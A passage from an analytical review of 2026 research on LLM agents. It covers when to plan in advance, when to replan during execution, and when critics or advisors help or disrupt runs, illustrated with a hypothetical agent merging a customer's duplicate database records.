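Lu and colleagues then trained the models to use plans. They rewarded a model first for following a plan, then for writing good ones, and finally for succeeding at both together. The trained models scored 2.8 to 7.1 points higher on average than the same models trained by trial and error without plans. This gain is hard to credit to the plans alone, because the planned version also received more detailed rewards and updated its plan after every step. The training does address a weakness in many planning systems, where the agent has never been taught to use the planner's output.

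### Tasks that only read data

Planning the whole task in advance could also save money, because the agent does not have to reason after every action. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, tested whether planning this way makes agents less accurate. Their agents answered questions from databases and Wikipedia. For example, to find out whether Google or Instagram's parent company has more employees, an agent has to look up Google, look up Instagram to find its parent, and compare the two companies' employee numbers.

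One version of the agent wrote all the tool calls at the start and replanned only if a call failed, usually because it returned nothing. The other chose each call after reading the previous result. Both had the same tools, the same worked examples, and limits of 30 calls and eight retries. Testing four models on five sets of questions gave 20 comparisons. The full plan was more accurate in 11 and step-by-step planning in 9. In 15 comparisons, the two were within three percentage points.

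The step-by-step agent read between 1.3 and 4.7 times as much text as the agent with a full plan, because it had to process the tool descriptions and its own history again at every step. Neither method was consistently better on longer or more branching questions, although by the simple arithmetic of the previous section, a good plan should help more on longer tasks.

The largest differences came from particular models. Gemini 3 Flash was 17 points more accurate with a full plan on one set of database questions, while Qwen3-235B was 10 points more accurate step by step on the Wikipedia questions. Gemini's problem was repetition when it worked step by step. On the Wikipedia questions, it made an identically worded call at least twice in 46% of tasks, against 6% with a full plan. In one run, it kept repeating a failed search for the occupations of the film director John Schlesinger. With a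 full plan, the same search failed, but Gemini moved on to the other director in the question and later tried a more specific search.

Otani and colleagues suggest that an agent that has to rewrite the whole remaining plan is more likely to notice that its approach isn't working. This is plausible, but the test may have put the step-by-step agents at a disadvantage. To treat both versions alike, the researchers did not use the models' built-in tool-calling format, which is designed for one step or a few at a time.

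To test whether plans are brittle, Otani and colleagues also made the tools less reliable. The database stopped accepting approximate names, and the Wikipedia search returned one document instead of ten. Accuracy mostly fell by similar amounts for both methods. Gemini again did much worse step by step, losing 19 points on the Wikipedia questions, compared with 6.5 with a full plan. GPT-5 mini, by contrast, lost 7 points with a full plan and none step by step.

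These tasks only read data, so a bad search wastes some time and text, and the agent can search again. Near-equal accuracy is therefore no evidence against the idea that plans matter more when actions have lasting effects, and Otani and colleagues limit their own conclusion to well-defined tasks of this kind. Their trigger for replanning would also be a poor safeguard on tasks that change data, because it responds only when a call fails. A call that deleted Anna's old record would succeed, and the agent would carry on with the plan.

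### Whether agents follow the plan

A plan can prevent mistakes only if it influences what the agent does. Hirzel and Jabbarvand studied this influence in programming agents that fix real software bugs. Their standard plan has four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code, and check that the change works. A developer wrote it in advance, and it is the same for every bug. They compared this plan with no plan, with plans that omitted, added or reordered phases, and with the standard plan plus a reminder every five steps.

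Their compliance score combines three fractions. One is the share of the planned phases that the agent carries out at all. Another is the share that first appear in the right order. The last falls when the agent adds phases that the plan does not contain. The score is the cube root of their product. Suppose an agent finds the code, changes it, runs some existing tests and submits. It has carried out two of four phases, both in order, and added one of its own, so its score is

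(2/4 × 2/4 × 4/5)^(1/3) ≈ 0.58.

The score measures whether the agent did each kind of work, but not how well, so a useless test gets the same credit as a good one.

All four models fixed more bugs with the standard plan than without a plan. The difference was small for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, which largely follow the same workflow unprompted. It was much larger for DeepSeek-R1, even though that model followed the plan least faithfully. A plan can apparently help an agent stay on the task even if the agent skips parts of it. Without one, the DeepSeek models tended to look at the code, change it and stop.

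With Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, successful runs clearly followed the plan more closely than failed ones. With GPT-5 mini, they followed it slightly less closely, probably because the model skipped the reproduction test on easy bugs and followed the whole plan on hard ones. A monitor that treated every departure from the plan as an error would raise many false alarms with GPT-5 mini.

Leaving a phase out of the plan had a surprisingly strong effect. When the plan omitted the reproduction test, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small wrote such tests less consistently than they did with no plan, and they fixed notably fewer bugs than with the standard plan. They seem to have treated the omission as an instruction to skip the test. When the plan omitted the final check, GPT-5 mini did much worse, because it relied on that check to catch its own bad patches. Hirzel and Jabbarvand conclude that an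 incomplete plan does more damage than none. DeepSeek-R1's results dropped the most, but they support this conclusion less than they seem to, because in 349 tasks without the reproduction phase the model wrote tool calls in the wrong format, and many runs ended before it had done much work on the bug.

Adding sensible steps did not reliably help either. DeepSeek-V3 did worse when told to run the project's existing tests at the start and end, apparently because the long test output distracted it from the bug. Changing the order of the steps had little effect. DeepSeek-V3 fixed 196 bugs instead of 191 when the plan put the code change before the reproduction test, but the difference disappeared when the researchers excluded tasks whose results varied between identical runs. Devstral-small mostly did not follow the new order.

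The reminders were the most successful variation, improving results for every model, including on the tasks with stable results. But the compliance score rose noticeably only for DeepSeek-V3, so the reminders probably do more than make agents go through the plan's phases. Hirzel and Jabbarvand observe that the reminders bring an agent back from side issues, such as exploring unrelated folders. By then, thousands of words of code and error messages may have come after the original plan.

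The researchers repeated the study on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of bugs that the models are less likely to have seen in training. Compliance was 13% lower on average, as the agents spent most of their effort searching and editing and often did not reach the final check. The sample had only 31 tasks, all of them bugs that at least one model had fixed with the standard plan, so it cannot give a fair estimate of how much that plan helps on harder work.

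### Guidance learned from earlier runs

A planner that has seen earlier attempts at a task should have more information than one that has only read the task. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, using OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks for agents. They ran each task three times and counted the tasks on which all three runs succeeded, which measures reliability better than the average success rate does.

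In the first test, three smaller models wrote a plan from the task alone and reused it in every run. This had no consistent benefit. With random variation in the models' output switched off both with and without the plan, the fixed plan raised the share of tasks solved in all three runs from 16.6% to 21.9% for one model, left it almost unchanged for another, and lowered it from 20.5% to 16.9% for the third. Reusing a plan makes an agent more consistent, but the agent may then repeat the same mistakes in every run.

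Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues worked with larger models. After several runs of a task, a language model compared the successes and failures and wrote a plan for the next runs, and they repeated this process to refine the plan. The table shows the share of tasks solved in all three runs.

| Model | No plan | Plan from earlier runs | Refined plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 61.8% | 65.1% |
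| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3% | 63.2% | 66.2% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 38.2% | 43.5% | 42.4% |

The plans helped GPT-5 and Kimi but made Claude less reliable. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suspect this happened because Claude often solves tasks with code. Code can change files without visibly changing the screen, so the model that reviewed the runs may have missed what went wrong and written incomplete guidance.

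All the figures in the table come from runs with clarified instructions, which spelled out what would count as success. The clarification alone raised GPT-5's score from 45.4% to 57.6%, a larger gain than both rounds of planning together produced. It raised Claude's score from 61.2% to 67.3% and Kimi's by only 2.5 points. GPT-5 and Claude therefore gained more from a clear statement of the goal than from a list of steps. However, the researchers consulted the grading program when they wrote the clarifications, and a real supervisor has no such exact definition of success.

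Planning from earlier runs is also hardest when mistakes are permanent, because the planner needs several attempts at the task and reliable knowledge of which ones succeeded. A company could rehearse merging Anna's records only on a copy of its database.

*Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* avoids repeated attempts at the same task by learning from other tasks of the same kind. It collects an agent's failures on training tasks and sorts them into common errors and remedies. It then runs the agent under several strategies and records which one worked best on each task. Given these results, a language model selects the guidance that would have helped. Finally, a small advisor model learns to produce this guidance from the task description alone, before the agent starts.

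The guidance improved results in all four areas tested, each with a single evaluation run. A financial research agent that already led its benchmark met 56.6% of the grading criteria, up from 52.9%. With a much smaller model as the agent, accuracy in writing database queries rose from 40.0% to 43.1%, and coverage of expert checklists in long reports rose from 49.7% to 54.5%. The largest gain was in WebShop, a simulated online store, where the share of perfect purchases rose from 3.8% to 23.2%.

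WebShop gives an example of good early guidance. A purchase ends the run, so an agent that buys the wrong size cannot correct the mistake. Most of the lost points came from the agent failing to select options such as size and colour. Telling it to inspect all the option buttons did not help, but telling it to click the button labelled "xx-large" before buying did. This improvement required little foresight, since the size was in the customer's request and a simple text-matching rule could extract it. That part of the guidance alone raised the share of perfect purchases to 19.4%.

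The stronger financial agent benefited from more general guidance, such as an instruction to cover every company named in the question. When the researchers removed these general directions, the whole gain disappeared. A capable agent can probably work out how a general rule applies to its case, while a weak one needs to be told the exact action. A supervisor who writes the same plan for both may give one of them the wrong level of detail.

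### Mistakes that a plan passes on

Plans mostly reduce failures to carry out a sound approach, such as when an agent drifts into a side issue, skips a check, or does something other than what it has just decided to do. A plan in the prompt makes these lapses less common, reminders reduce them further, and enforcement can eliminate the last kind. None of these measures corrects a wrong belief about the task, and they may make it more damaging because the agent acts on it more consistently.

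Hirzel and Jabbarvand inspected some of the bugs that agents fixed only when they had no plan. The standard plan told the agent to write a test that reproduced the bug before changing any code. In the inspected cases, the agent wrote an incorrect test, then repeatedly changed the code to satisfy it, and each change was a reasonable response to the test. Without the plan, the same model skipped the test and fixed the bug. After excluding chance variation, the researchers found only 4 to 16 such cases per model. Some of the successes without a plan may also reflect memory, since the models could have seen the published fixes in training. Even so, the inspected cases show that following a plan can lead an agent to fail.

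The database queries in *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* show how a planner can acquire such a belief. The advisor saw the question but not the structure of the database, so it had to guess which tables the query would need. Its advice produced only about a quarter of the improvement gained by rerunning each question with the best strategy known for it. Some of the advice did harm when the agent applied it where it didn't fit, for example by adding a table the query didn't need.

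In both cases the agent could try again or write another query. If it followed a plan to keep Anna's newest record and deleted the old one, it could not try again, however carefully it had first checked the spelling of her name and the record number. Sampling four plans instead of one would not help if all four shared the mistake, because the graph would then contain no route that keeps the old record.

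## When should a plan be changed during execution?

An agent with a bad plan for Anna's records can still avoid the damage if something makes it change the plan before the deletion. Most systems, however, replan only after something has gone wrong, which is too late to prevent a deletion.

### What triggers replanning

One reason to change a plan is an observation that contradicts what the plan predicted. TAPE replans at any such difference, while other systems require stronger evidence. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, built an agent for games such as Overcooked, in which two players share a kitchen. The agent estimates its partner's current job from the partner's movements. When the movements become too improbable under that estimate, the agent drops its own job and replans. Goel and colleagues point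 out that a plan can become obsolete before any action fails. The plan of Anna's agent would become obsolete in this way if a colleague merged the two records by hand while the agent was still copying the address.

An agent can also replan when a precondition of its plan no longer holds. In the simulated households of *From Failures to Supervision* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), someone may close a cabinet that the robot left open, or move an object after the robot has seen it. *Ego2World* (2026) tests agents on simulated cooking tasks. If the agent has not seen a needed object for more than a set number of steps, it goes back to look before it continues, because its information may be out of date. Anna's agent could likewise reread the old record just before deleting it, in case someone has added an order since step 1.

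The other common triggers are repeated failure at one subgoal and a report from the agent that it cannot continue. Both depend on someone recognising the failure.

### Counting failures or demanding evidence

Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues (2026), in *State-Centric Decision Process*, who are a different team from TAPE's, use a plan that lists target states instead of actions. Each target is a statement about how the world should look, specific enough to check against the agent's next observation. A language model proposes one target after another until it reaches the goal. The agent then works through the list:

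1. It chooses an action that should make the next target true.
2. A validator, also a language model, reads the result and counts how many of the next targets now hold.
3. If at least one holds, the agent moves on. If none does, it tries a different action for the same target.
4. After a set number of consecutive failures at one target, the model discards the rest of the plan and proposes new targets, starting from the last confirmed state.

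This separates a bad action from a bad plan, since a single failed action uses up one attempt but does not change the plan. On 30 tasks in ScienceWorld, a text-based science laboratory, the method scored 59.2 on average with GPT-4, against 47.9 for the best earlier method that needed no training. Without replanning, it scored 27.5. But that version stopped when it ran out of attempts, so the result doesn't show how replanning compares with continuing on the old plan. The researchers also rescaled that version's score according to how much of the plan the agent had confirmed before stopping.

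Replanning helped more in some environments than in others. ScienceWorld runs that replanned once still succeeded, while success on TravelPlanner, a test of planning trips under constraints such as a budget, fell steadily as the number of replans rose. A new plan cannot help when none of the available options satisfies the constraints. Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues conclude that replanning helps in proportion to how recoverable the environment is. Runs that need several replans are probably also harder to begin with, but the conclusion makes sense when failure triggers the replanning, because the new plan, like late advice, may come after a mistake that cannot be undone.

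The trigger also depends on the validator. When the researchers made the validator approve everything, the ScienceWorld score fell to 15.7, below the score without replanning. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, the validator's verdict that the agent had reached the goal matched the correctness of the final answer in only 60% of cases.

For Anna's records, the wording and order of the targets would matter. "Only one record for Anna remains" is true even if the agent deletes the wrong record, so the validator would approve it. "The remaining record has 37 orders" would fail, but only after the deletion. If the plan includes the target "the new record has all 37 orders" before the deletion, a failure stops the agent while both records still exist.

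The supervisor in GameBoyWorlds changes plans much less readily. Ashok and colleagues let the executor press up to five buttons in each attempt at a subgoal. After every failed attempt, the supervisor decides whether the executor carried out a sound plan badly or the plan itself is flawed. Repeated failure does not count as evidence against the plan. To revise it, the supervisor must name something visible on the screen that is incompatible with it, and it may do so at most twice in a run. A revision replaces the current subgoal and all later ones but keeps those the executor has already cleared. The supervisor also compares the current screen with the one on which the executor cleared its last subgoal, to check whether the failed attempt has undone that progress.

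Changing a plan after repeated failures can discard a sound plan that the agent carried out badly, while waiting for visible evidence against the plan can keep a bad one when the problem is off screen. Agents in GameBoyWorlds often fail because they misjudge where things are, so it is reasonable to require visible evidence before changing the plan. Ashok and colleagues did not test the revision rule separately. Their full supervisor did about as well as one that only wrote hints, with 10 wins, 8 ties and 9 losses, so planning and revision together had no clear benefit.

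Like Otani and colleagues' trigger, both rules have the weakness that they respond only to failure. The search that finds Anna's 37 orders succeeds, so none of the three would respond to it.

### Exploring before the first lasting change

In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) studied how plans change once an agent has seen the environment, using 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and setting it as the home store. A small model, GPT-5 nano, wrote a plan and tried to carry it out. If it repeatedly failed at a subgoal, it could write one new plan based on what had happened.

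The new plans were less like human ones. The share of human-written steps with an exact counterpart in the model's plan fell from 60.6% to 56.1% when the model planned in ordinary English, and from 67.7% to 59.0% when it used PDDL, a formal planning language. Yet the agent completed significantly more subgoals with the new plans, and it also completed more whole tasks. Aghzal and colleagues infer that exploring a website leads to plans that are easier to carry out.

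Some of the lost resemblance may come from the replanning instructions. If the model judged that it could save the old plan, it had to list only the remaining steps, so steps it had already completed could count as missing. The share of missing steps in the PDDL plans rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. Better plans may not explain all of the gain in completed subgoals either, because replanning gave the agent another attempt and the study didn't test retrying the old plan. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was particularly weak at carrying out plans and gained very little from replanning.

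Even so, resemblance to a human plan seems a poor guide to whether a plan will work on a particular website. An agent that knows which menus and buttons exist can leave out steps that sounded sensible beforehand. But these agents explored by attempting the task and failing. On a shopping site, a failed attempt may only leave something in the basket, but Anna's agent could make the deletion while exploring.

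The agent can get much of the same information without changing anything. It can search for Anna, open both records, and list their orders and invoices before writing the plan. A developer could enforce this by withholding every tool that changes data until the plan is ready. Aghzal and colleagues did not test this kind of read-only exploration, so their results support it only indirectly.

The agent cannot learn everything by reading. For instance, the database might reject an attempt to move an unpaid invoice, and the agent would find this out only by trying. The plan should put that attempt early, while both records still exist and a failure would do little harm.

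### When planner and agent disagree about the facts

Looking first helps only if the planner and the agent read the situation correctly. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, measured how often the two disagree. A planner model set subgoals, and an actor model carried them out. Before each handover, both models filled in a fixed form describing the same scene, without seeing each other's answers. In Sokoban, the form covered the number of boxes, the number of targets, how many boxes were on targets, and what lay on each side of the player. A program counted a mismatch if any entry differed.

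The researchers tested the models on 200 Sokoban puzzles and 150 levels of MiniGrid, a grid world with keys and doors. They ran each puzzle and level eight times and gave the models the scene either as a screenshot or as text.

| Planner and actor | Mismatch with screenshots | Mismatch with text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in both roles | 26.5% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in both roles | 41.6% | 2.5% |
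| Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 | 64.0% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra | 61.9% | 9.4% |

Part of this is noise, because a model often gives conflicting answers when asked twice about the same screenshot. On a fixed set of screenshots, Opus 5's answers conflicted about 27% of the time within one role and 50% across the two roles. The rates for text, which are more relevant to an agent that works with a customer database, are much lower for these strong models, though not for all the weaker ones.

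Li and colleagues also found at least one mismatch in 85% of failed runs, but this is weak evidence about what caused the failures. If 26.5% of handovers contain a mismatch and mismatches occur independently, about 95% of runs with ten handovers will contain at least one, whether or not the runs succeed.

A more informative experiment tested whether the actor hands control back when it should. In 300 Sokoban positions, the actor received subgoals that were either achievable or blocked. GPT-5.6 Sol handed back only 0.4% of the blocked ones. When its prompt included relevant facts about the position, supplied by Opus 5, it handed back 94.5%. Irrelevant text of similar length had no effect. With the same kind of help, the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B improved only from 5.0% to 29.2%. A supervisor who relies on the agent to report an impossible plan may therefore get no report, because the agent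 doesn't realise the plan is impossible.

Supplying correct facts throughout a run also raised success. With GPT-5.6 Sol as planner and GPT-5.6 Terra as actor, facts taken directly from the game reduced mismatches from 61.9% to 7.3% and raised success from 47.2% to 84.1%. The true gain is probably smaller, because the baseline seems to include a second game. Li and colleagues describe this as a Sokoban experiment, but their results without added facts are identical to those they report for Sokoban and MiniGrid combined. The same pair solved 38.6% of MiniGrid tasks, so its baseline on Sokoban alone was probably nearer 54%. When GPT-5.5 was the actor, success rose only from 67.8% to 72.2%, even though mismatches fell sharply.

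Most real tasks have no such source of perfect facts, so Li and colleagues built a version that pauses all actions when the two forms differ, shows both models the disputed entries and lets them discuss the difference. This version raised MiniGrid success from 38.6% to 54.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, but added only about one percentage point on ordinary desktop tasks. It also cannot catch an error that both models share, such as the belief that Anna's newest record is the complete one.

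The pause matters most for irreversible actions. In the ordinary version, the actor chooses an action and reports its status in the same reply, and the program carries out the action before returning control to the planner. A report that the subgoal is impossible therefore reaches the planner one action late. In one Sokoban example, the actor misread a box's position as one column too far right and pushed right twice instead of once, which made the puzzle unsolvable. Returning control to the planner after the second push would not have helped.

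### Late signals and false signals

A signal to replan can come too late to prevent damage, or it can lead the agent to abandon a sound plan. A more sensitive trigger produces fewer late signals but more false ones, so the right sensitivity depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

Suppose that, given what the agent has seen, the plan is wrong with probability p. Carrying on with a wrong plan costs L. Writing a new plan costs c, and the new plan is itself wrong with probability w. The expected cost is pL if the agent carries on and c + wL if it replans, so replanning is better when

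p > w + c/L.

Suppose replanning takes two steps of work (c) and the new plan has a 5% chance of being wrong (w). If the agent can repair a mistake in four steps, it should replan only when the current plan is more than 55% likely to be wrong. If a mistake ruins a task worth 100 steps, it should replan at anything above 7%. The agent should therefore replan much more readily when mistakes cannot be undone. But the threshold never falls below w, however large the loss, because replacing a plan with one that is more likely to be wrong increases the expected loss.

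The agent can often do better by checking the plan before discarding it. If a harmless look-up costs one step and settles whether the plan is wrong, the agent has to replan only when it is. Checking is then better than carrying on when

p > 1/(L − c − wL).

The threshold drops to about 1% in the 100-step case but stays at about 56% in the four-step case. These numbers are only illustrative, and a real look-up may not settle the question. Still, the most useful signal before a deletion is probably an instruction to stop and check. Tewari (2026) reaches a related result with a mathematical model in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*. In that model, diagnosing a problem before deciding what to do is worthwhile only if the diagnosis could change the decision.

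The harm from a false signal goes beyond the time it takes to write a new plan. Tewari adds a penalty for every step that changes, because people may have approved the old plan or arranged their own work around it. Replanning time can also matter. In *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026), which concerns robots and other embodied agents, replanning gets slower as the history the model must read grows, so a controller decides at each opportunity whether to replan.

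Goel and colleagues show how much unnecessary replanning a system can avoid. Agents with simple triggers earned a similar reward but replanned more than 100 times per game, roughly a hundred times as often as Goel and colleagues' agent. Their agent acts on a contradiction only if its previous estimate of the partner's job was stable and confident and enough time has passed since the last interruption. These conditions keep it from reacting to odd movements that mean nothing.

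In a cooking game, reacting a little late usually means that both players do the same job for a while. Before a permanent deletion, rules that delay replanning could be dangerous. If the agent had to wait after replanning at step 5, it might ignore a warning at step 6 and delete the record at step 7. Waiting for several failures before replanning is also risky. If each failed attempt has a 10% chance of doing permanent harm, the chance of harm by the third failure is about 27%. A system could reasonably be slow to replan between reversible steps and quick to stop before an irreversible one.

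The signal to change a plan has to come from a prediction, because a threshold crossed after the record is gone cannot bring it back. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) describes a robot that replans when its plan may no longer be likely enough to succeed. For example, it replans when its vision model is confident about an object from a distance but becomes unsure as the robot approaches. The robot can then stop before it acts on the mistake.

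Yuan and colleagues created training data for a household robot by having a second model block some bad actions in advance and diagnose others after they had failed. After training, the robot's planner succeeded in 76.2% of test cases, up from 33.3%. There were only 21 cases, and the training data mixed both kinds of correction, so the result doesn't show whether the planner learned more from prevention than from recovery.

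If a supervisor writes down the assumptions behind each irreversible step, the agent or a simple program can check them against the database before that step. For example, the 37 orders on the old record contradict the instruction "delete the old record, which has no orders", but they don't contradict "keep the most recent record".

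## How much does advice after a step help, and when does it do harm?

Commenting on what an agent has just done can help it recover from a mistake, but it can also cause a run that was going well to fail. The earlier arithmetic on plans and advice included only the errors that advice repairs, not those it causes. In the experiments below, a simple warning reduced one agent's successes by almost half, while a trained advisor doubled another agent's success rate.

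### Counting rescues and disruptions

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, run an agent on the same N tasks twice, once alone and once with help. Some tasks fail both times and some succeed both times. The interesting ones are the C tasks that fail alone but succeed with help, which are recoveries, and the B tasks that succeed alone but fail with help, which are disruptions. Help therefore changes the success rate by

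(C − B)/N.

Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails alone. The recovery rate r is the share of those failures that help turns into successes, so C/N = pr. The disruption rate d is the share of the successes that help turns into failures, so B/N = (1 − p)d. Substituting gives

change in success = pr − (1 − p)d.

Help pays only if pr is larger than (1 − p)d, which is the same as

p > d/(r + d).

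Suppose an advisor rescues 30% of failing runs and spoils 10% of runs that would have succeeded. The threshold is then a 25% failure rate, above which the advice helps on average. An agent that fails 50% of its tasks without advice gains 15 percentage points from the rescues and loses 5 from the disruptions, a net gain of 10. An agent that fails 10% of its tasks gains 3 points and loses 9, a net loss of 6.

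The threshold also rises as recoveries become rarer, and it reaches 1 when no failure is recoverable. In the earlier example with 20 steps, advice did as well as a plan when 58% of errors were reversible. If advice also spoiled one in ten runs that would have succeeded without it, 69% of errors would have to be reversible for advice to do as well as a plan.

Measured values of r and d each partly reflect luck, because an agent often gets different results when it repeats a task. If an agent with a 10% chance of success on every task runs twice without advice, the second run will, on average, "recover" 10% of the failures and "disrupt" 90% of the successes. These two effects cancel out on average, so the net change in the success rate is still a fair measure of what advice does.

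### An accurate critic that made agents worse

Vasudev and colleagues trained a small language model to predict whether a run would fail, using 7,636 steps, each labelled with its run's final outcome. On tasks it had not seen, this critic had an AUROC of 0.94, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. AUROC is the probability that the critic gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen step from a failing run than to one from a successful run.

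When the critic estimated the risk of failure at above 60%, the system intervened, up to three times per run. In one version, the system left the action in place, warned the agent that the action might lead to failure, and asked it to reconsider. In the other, the system undid the action and let the agent try again. Only the warning is advice in the usual sense, and it doesn't identify the problem.

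The table shows success rates on HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, and on ALFWorld's household tasks. Each range covers two settings, one with the critic's raw scores and one with scores corrected for overconfidence.

| Tasks | Agent | Alone | With warnings | With actions undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–51.3% | 53.3–54.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–67.3% | 68.7–70.3% |
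| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–36.7% | 38.0–38.5% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 7.8–8.6% | 6.9–7.9% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.3% | 15.0–15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.5% | 15.8–16.6% |

The headline 26-point drop in MiniMax's score came from undoing actions. Warnings lowered its score by 27 to 29 points. On GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, warnings lowered MiniMax's score by more than 30 points, and neither warnings nor undoing actions improved any of the three agents.

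The largest gain on ALFWorld was 2.8 points, for Qwen with warnings, but the evidence for it is weak. The experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 4 points or more, and the reported p-value of 0.014 would be about 0.056 after a standard correction for testing four versions.

The critic did harm on HotPotQA even though the agent only looks things up there and has no records to damage. In every disrupted run, the agent would have answered correctly within its first two steps if left alone. When asked which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, Qwen immediately identified Laurie Metcalf. The critic intervened, so Qwen began a search, which set off another intervention, and Qwen eventually ran out of steps without answering. The share of MiniMax runs that ended with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

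A better critic would probably not have solved this. Vasudev and colleagues tried risk thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9, and Qwen stayed below its unaided score at all of them. Intervening at random, as often as the critic did, gave 49% success on HotPotQA, compared with 51% for the critic. They also estimated that undoing actions would gain between 4 and 8 points with a perfect critic, which would intervene only in runs that were going to fail.

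Adding an explanation written by the agent's own model to the warning had mixed effects. Qwen's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it reached alone, while MiniMax's fell further, from 36.7% to 24.7%.

Restricting interventions to later steps reduced the harm on HotPotQA, where many answers were right from the start. On ALFWorld, Qwen scored 5.8% with only late warnings, the same as its unaided score, so the whole gain from warnings seems to have come from early ones. The differences are small, but they suggest that a rule that prevents harm on easy tasks can also remove the benefit on hard ones.

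### The ALFWorld pilot

Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring p, r and d on a small sample before deploying an advisor. Their own pilot used Qwen on 50 ALFWorld tasks and found p = 0.89, r = 0.12 and d = 0.56. The threshold was therefore

0.56/(0.12 + 0.56) = 0.82.

Since 0.89 is above 0.82, help should pay, and the expected gain is

0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.045,

or 4.5 points. The pilot measured a gain of 4.7 points, but that agreement proves nothing, because all the numbers come from the same runs and the formula is only a way of counting them. The real test was whether the gain would reappear on the full set of 202 tasks. It did for Qwen, at 1 to 3 points.

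The pilot was also small. Its figures are consistent with 150 runs, of which 16 succeeded without help. Of those 16, 9 failed with help. With so few successes, the true disruption rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8, which would put the threshold between 0.71 and 0.87.

Now suppose that half of the recoverable failures had become irreversible. This is an illustration, and nobody has run the experiment. The recovery rate would fall from 0.12 to 0.06, and the threshold would rise to

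0.56/(0.06 + 0.56) = 0.90.

The agent's failure rate of 0.89 is now just below the threshold, and the gain of 4.5 points becomes a loss of about 0.8.

This calculation keeps p and d fixed, which is not quite realistic. An agent that can no longer repair its own mistakes will fail more often alone, and a higher p favours advice. If p rose to 0.92, advice would again gain about one point. However, the pilot's rates seem to come from the version that undoes actions, which could not work on an irreversible action, so halving r may still overstate how much that version helps.

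The closest to a real test with r near zero is a small SWE-bench experiment in which models wrote a software fix in one go, without tools or step-by-step revision. Qwen failed 90% of the tasks, yet warnings changed nothing and retries lowered its success by 2.2 points, which is within the noise. The high failure rate was no reason to intervene, because the agent had no way to use the help. But recovery was impossible only because the agent took no further steps, and the experiment included no actions with lasting effects.

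### The step at which advice works

A critic that predicts failure still has to give advice at the right moment. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of timing directly in *From Uncertainty to Action*. (This is a different team from the one that compared planners' and actors' views of a scene.) They took 1,864 finished runs from AppWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop, went back to every step except the last, inserted a message, and let the agent continue to the end. With four kinds of message, this produced about 82,000 continuations.

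The messages were a reflection by the agent's own model, feedback from a critic that had checked the work in a copy of the environment, a next action chosen by a stronger model, and guidance from an advisor with a list of common failure patterns. The agents ran on two open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B.

In AppWorld, every kind of message lowered the average score of successful runs when it came at a random step, by as much as 14 points for Gemma and 32 for Qwen. Some of this drop is luck, since a run picked for its success can only stay as good or get worse when the agent redoes part of it.

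Li and colleagues then asked whether an agent's uncertainty could show where to intervene. They calculated 14 measures of uncertainty, mostly from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. Together these detected failing runs with an AUROC of up to 0.73. But the measures that best detected failing runs were not the best at finding the step where help would work. The two rankings were almost unrelated for Gemma (a correlation of −0.12) and somewhat opposed for Qwen (−0.41). The most consistent guide to the right step was the model's own estimate of whether that step was correct, but its typical correlation with the benefit of the most robust kind of message was only 0.15.

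A supervisor who waits to see a mistake before giving advice will often be too late. In the AppWorld runs that advice could save, the first step that a judge marked as wrong was usually in the last third of the run, but advice helped most in the middle. Advice also helped less at steps judged wrong than at steps judged correct. Mistakes may be easier to prevent than to repair, or the judge may have noticed a misunderstanding only once it had produced a visible error.

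The team used these results to train a monitor called VoS, short for Value of Steering. It estimates how much a message at a given step would change the final score:

V(t) = E[score with a message at step t − score without it | uncertainty measures].

The monitor intervenes only if this estimate passes a threshold. Li and colleagues set the threshold so that the monitor would interrupt at most a chosen share of successful training runs, between 5% and 30%. This limit matters because advising every run once lowered Qwen's success on AppWorld by 9.9 points.

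VoS improved results in all 12 combinations of environment, agent and mode of use, by 7.8 points on average. The gains ranged from 1 point for Qwen in AppWorld to 26 for Qwen in ALFWorld.

Half of those 12 results depend on rolling back. In its offline form, the monitor waits until the run is over, chooses the most promising step, restores the environment to that point and has the agent continue from there with the message. This requires undoing everything the agent did after that step, which is possible in a simulator but not once a payment has gone out. The online form intervenes while the agent works, without rolling back. The published gains average 8.7 points offline and 6.9 online, so most of the benefit remains without rollback. Training the monitor still requires thousands of restarts from restored states.

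Part of the gain also comes from giving the agent another try. To account for this, Li and colleagues had the agent redo the same steps without a message and subtracted that change from the gain with advice. In online use, Qwen's small gain on AppWorld disappeared after this correction, while Gemma still gained about 5 points. On ALFWorld, the messages themselves added about 5 points for Gemma and 16 for Qwen.

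A VoS message contains a diagnosis, one concrete next action and up to two further actions, so it is partly a comment and partly a short plan.

### Training an advisor on results

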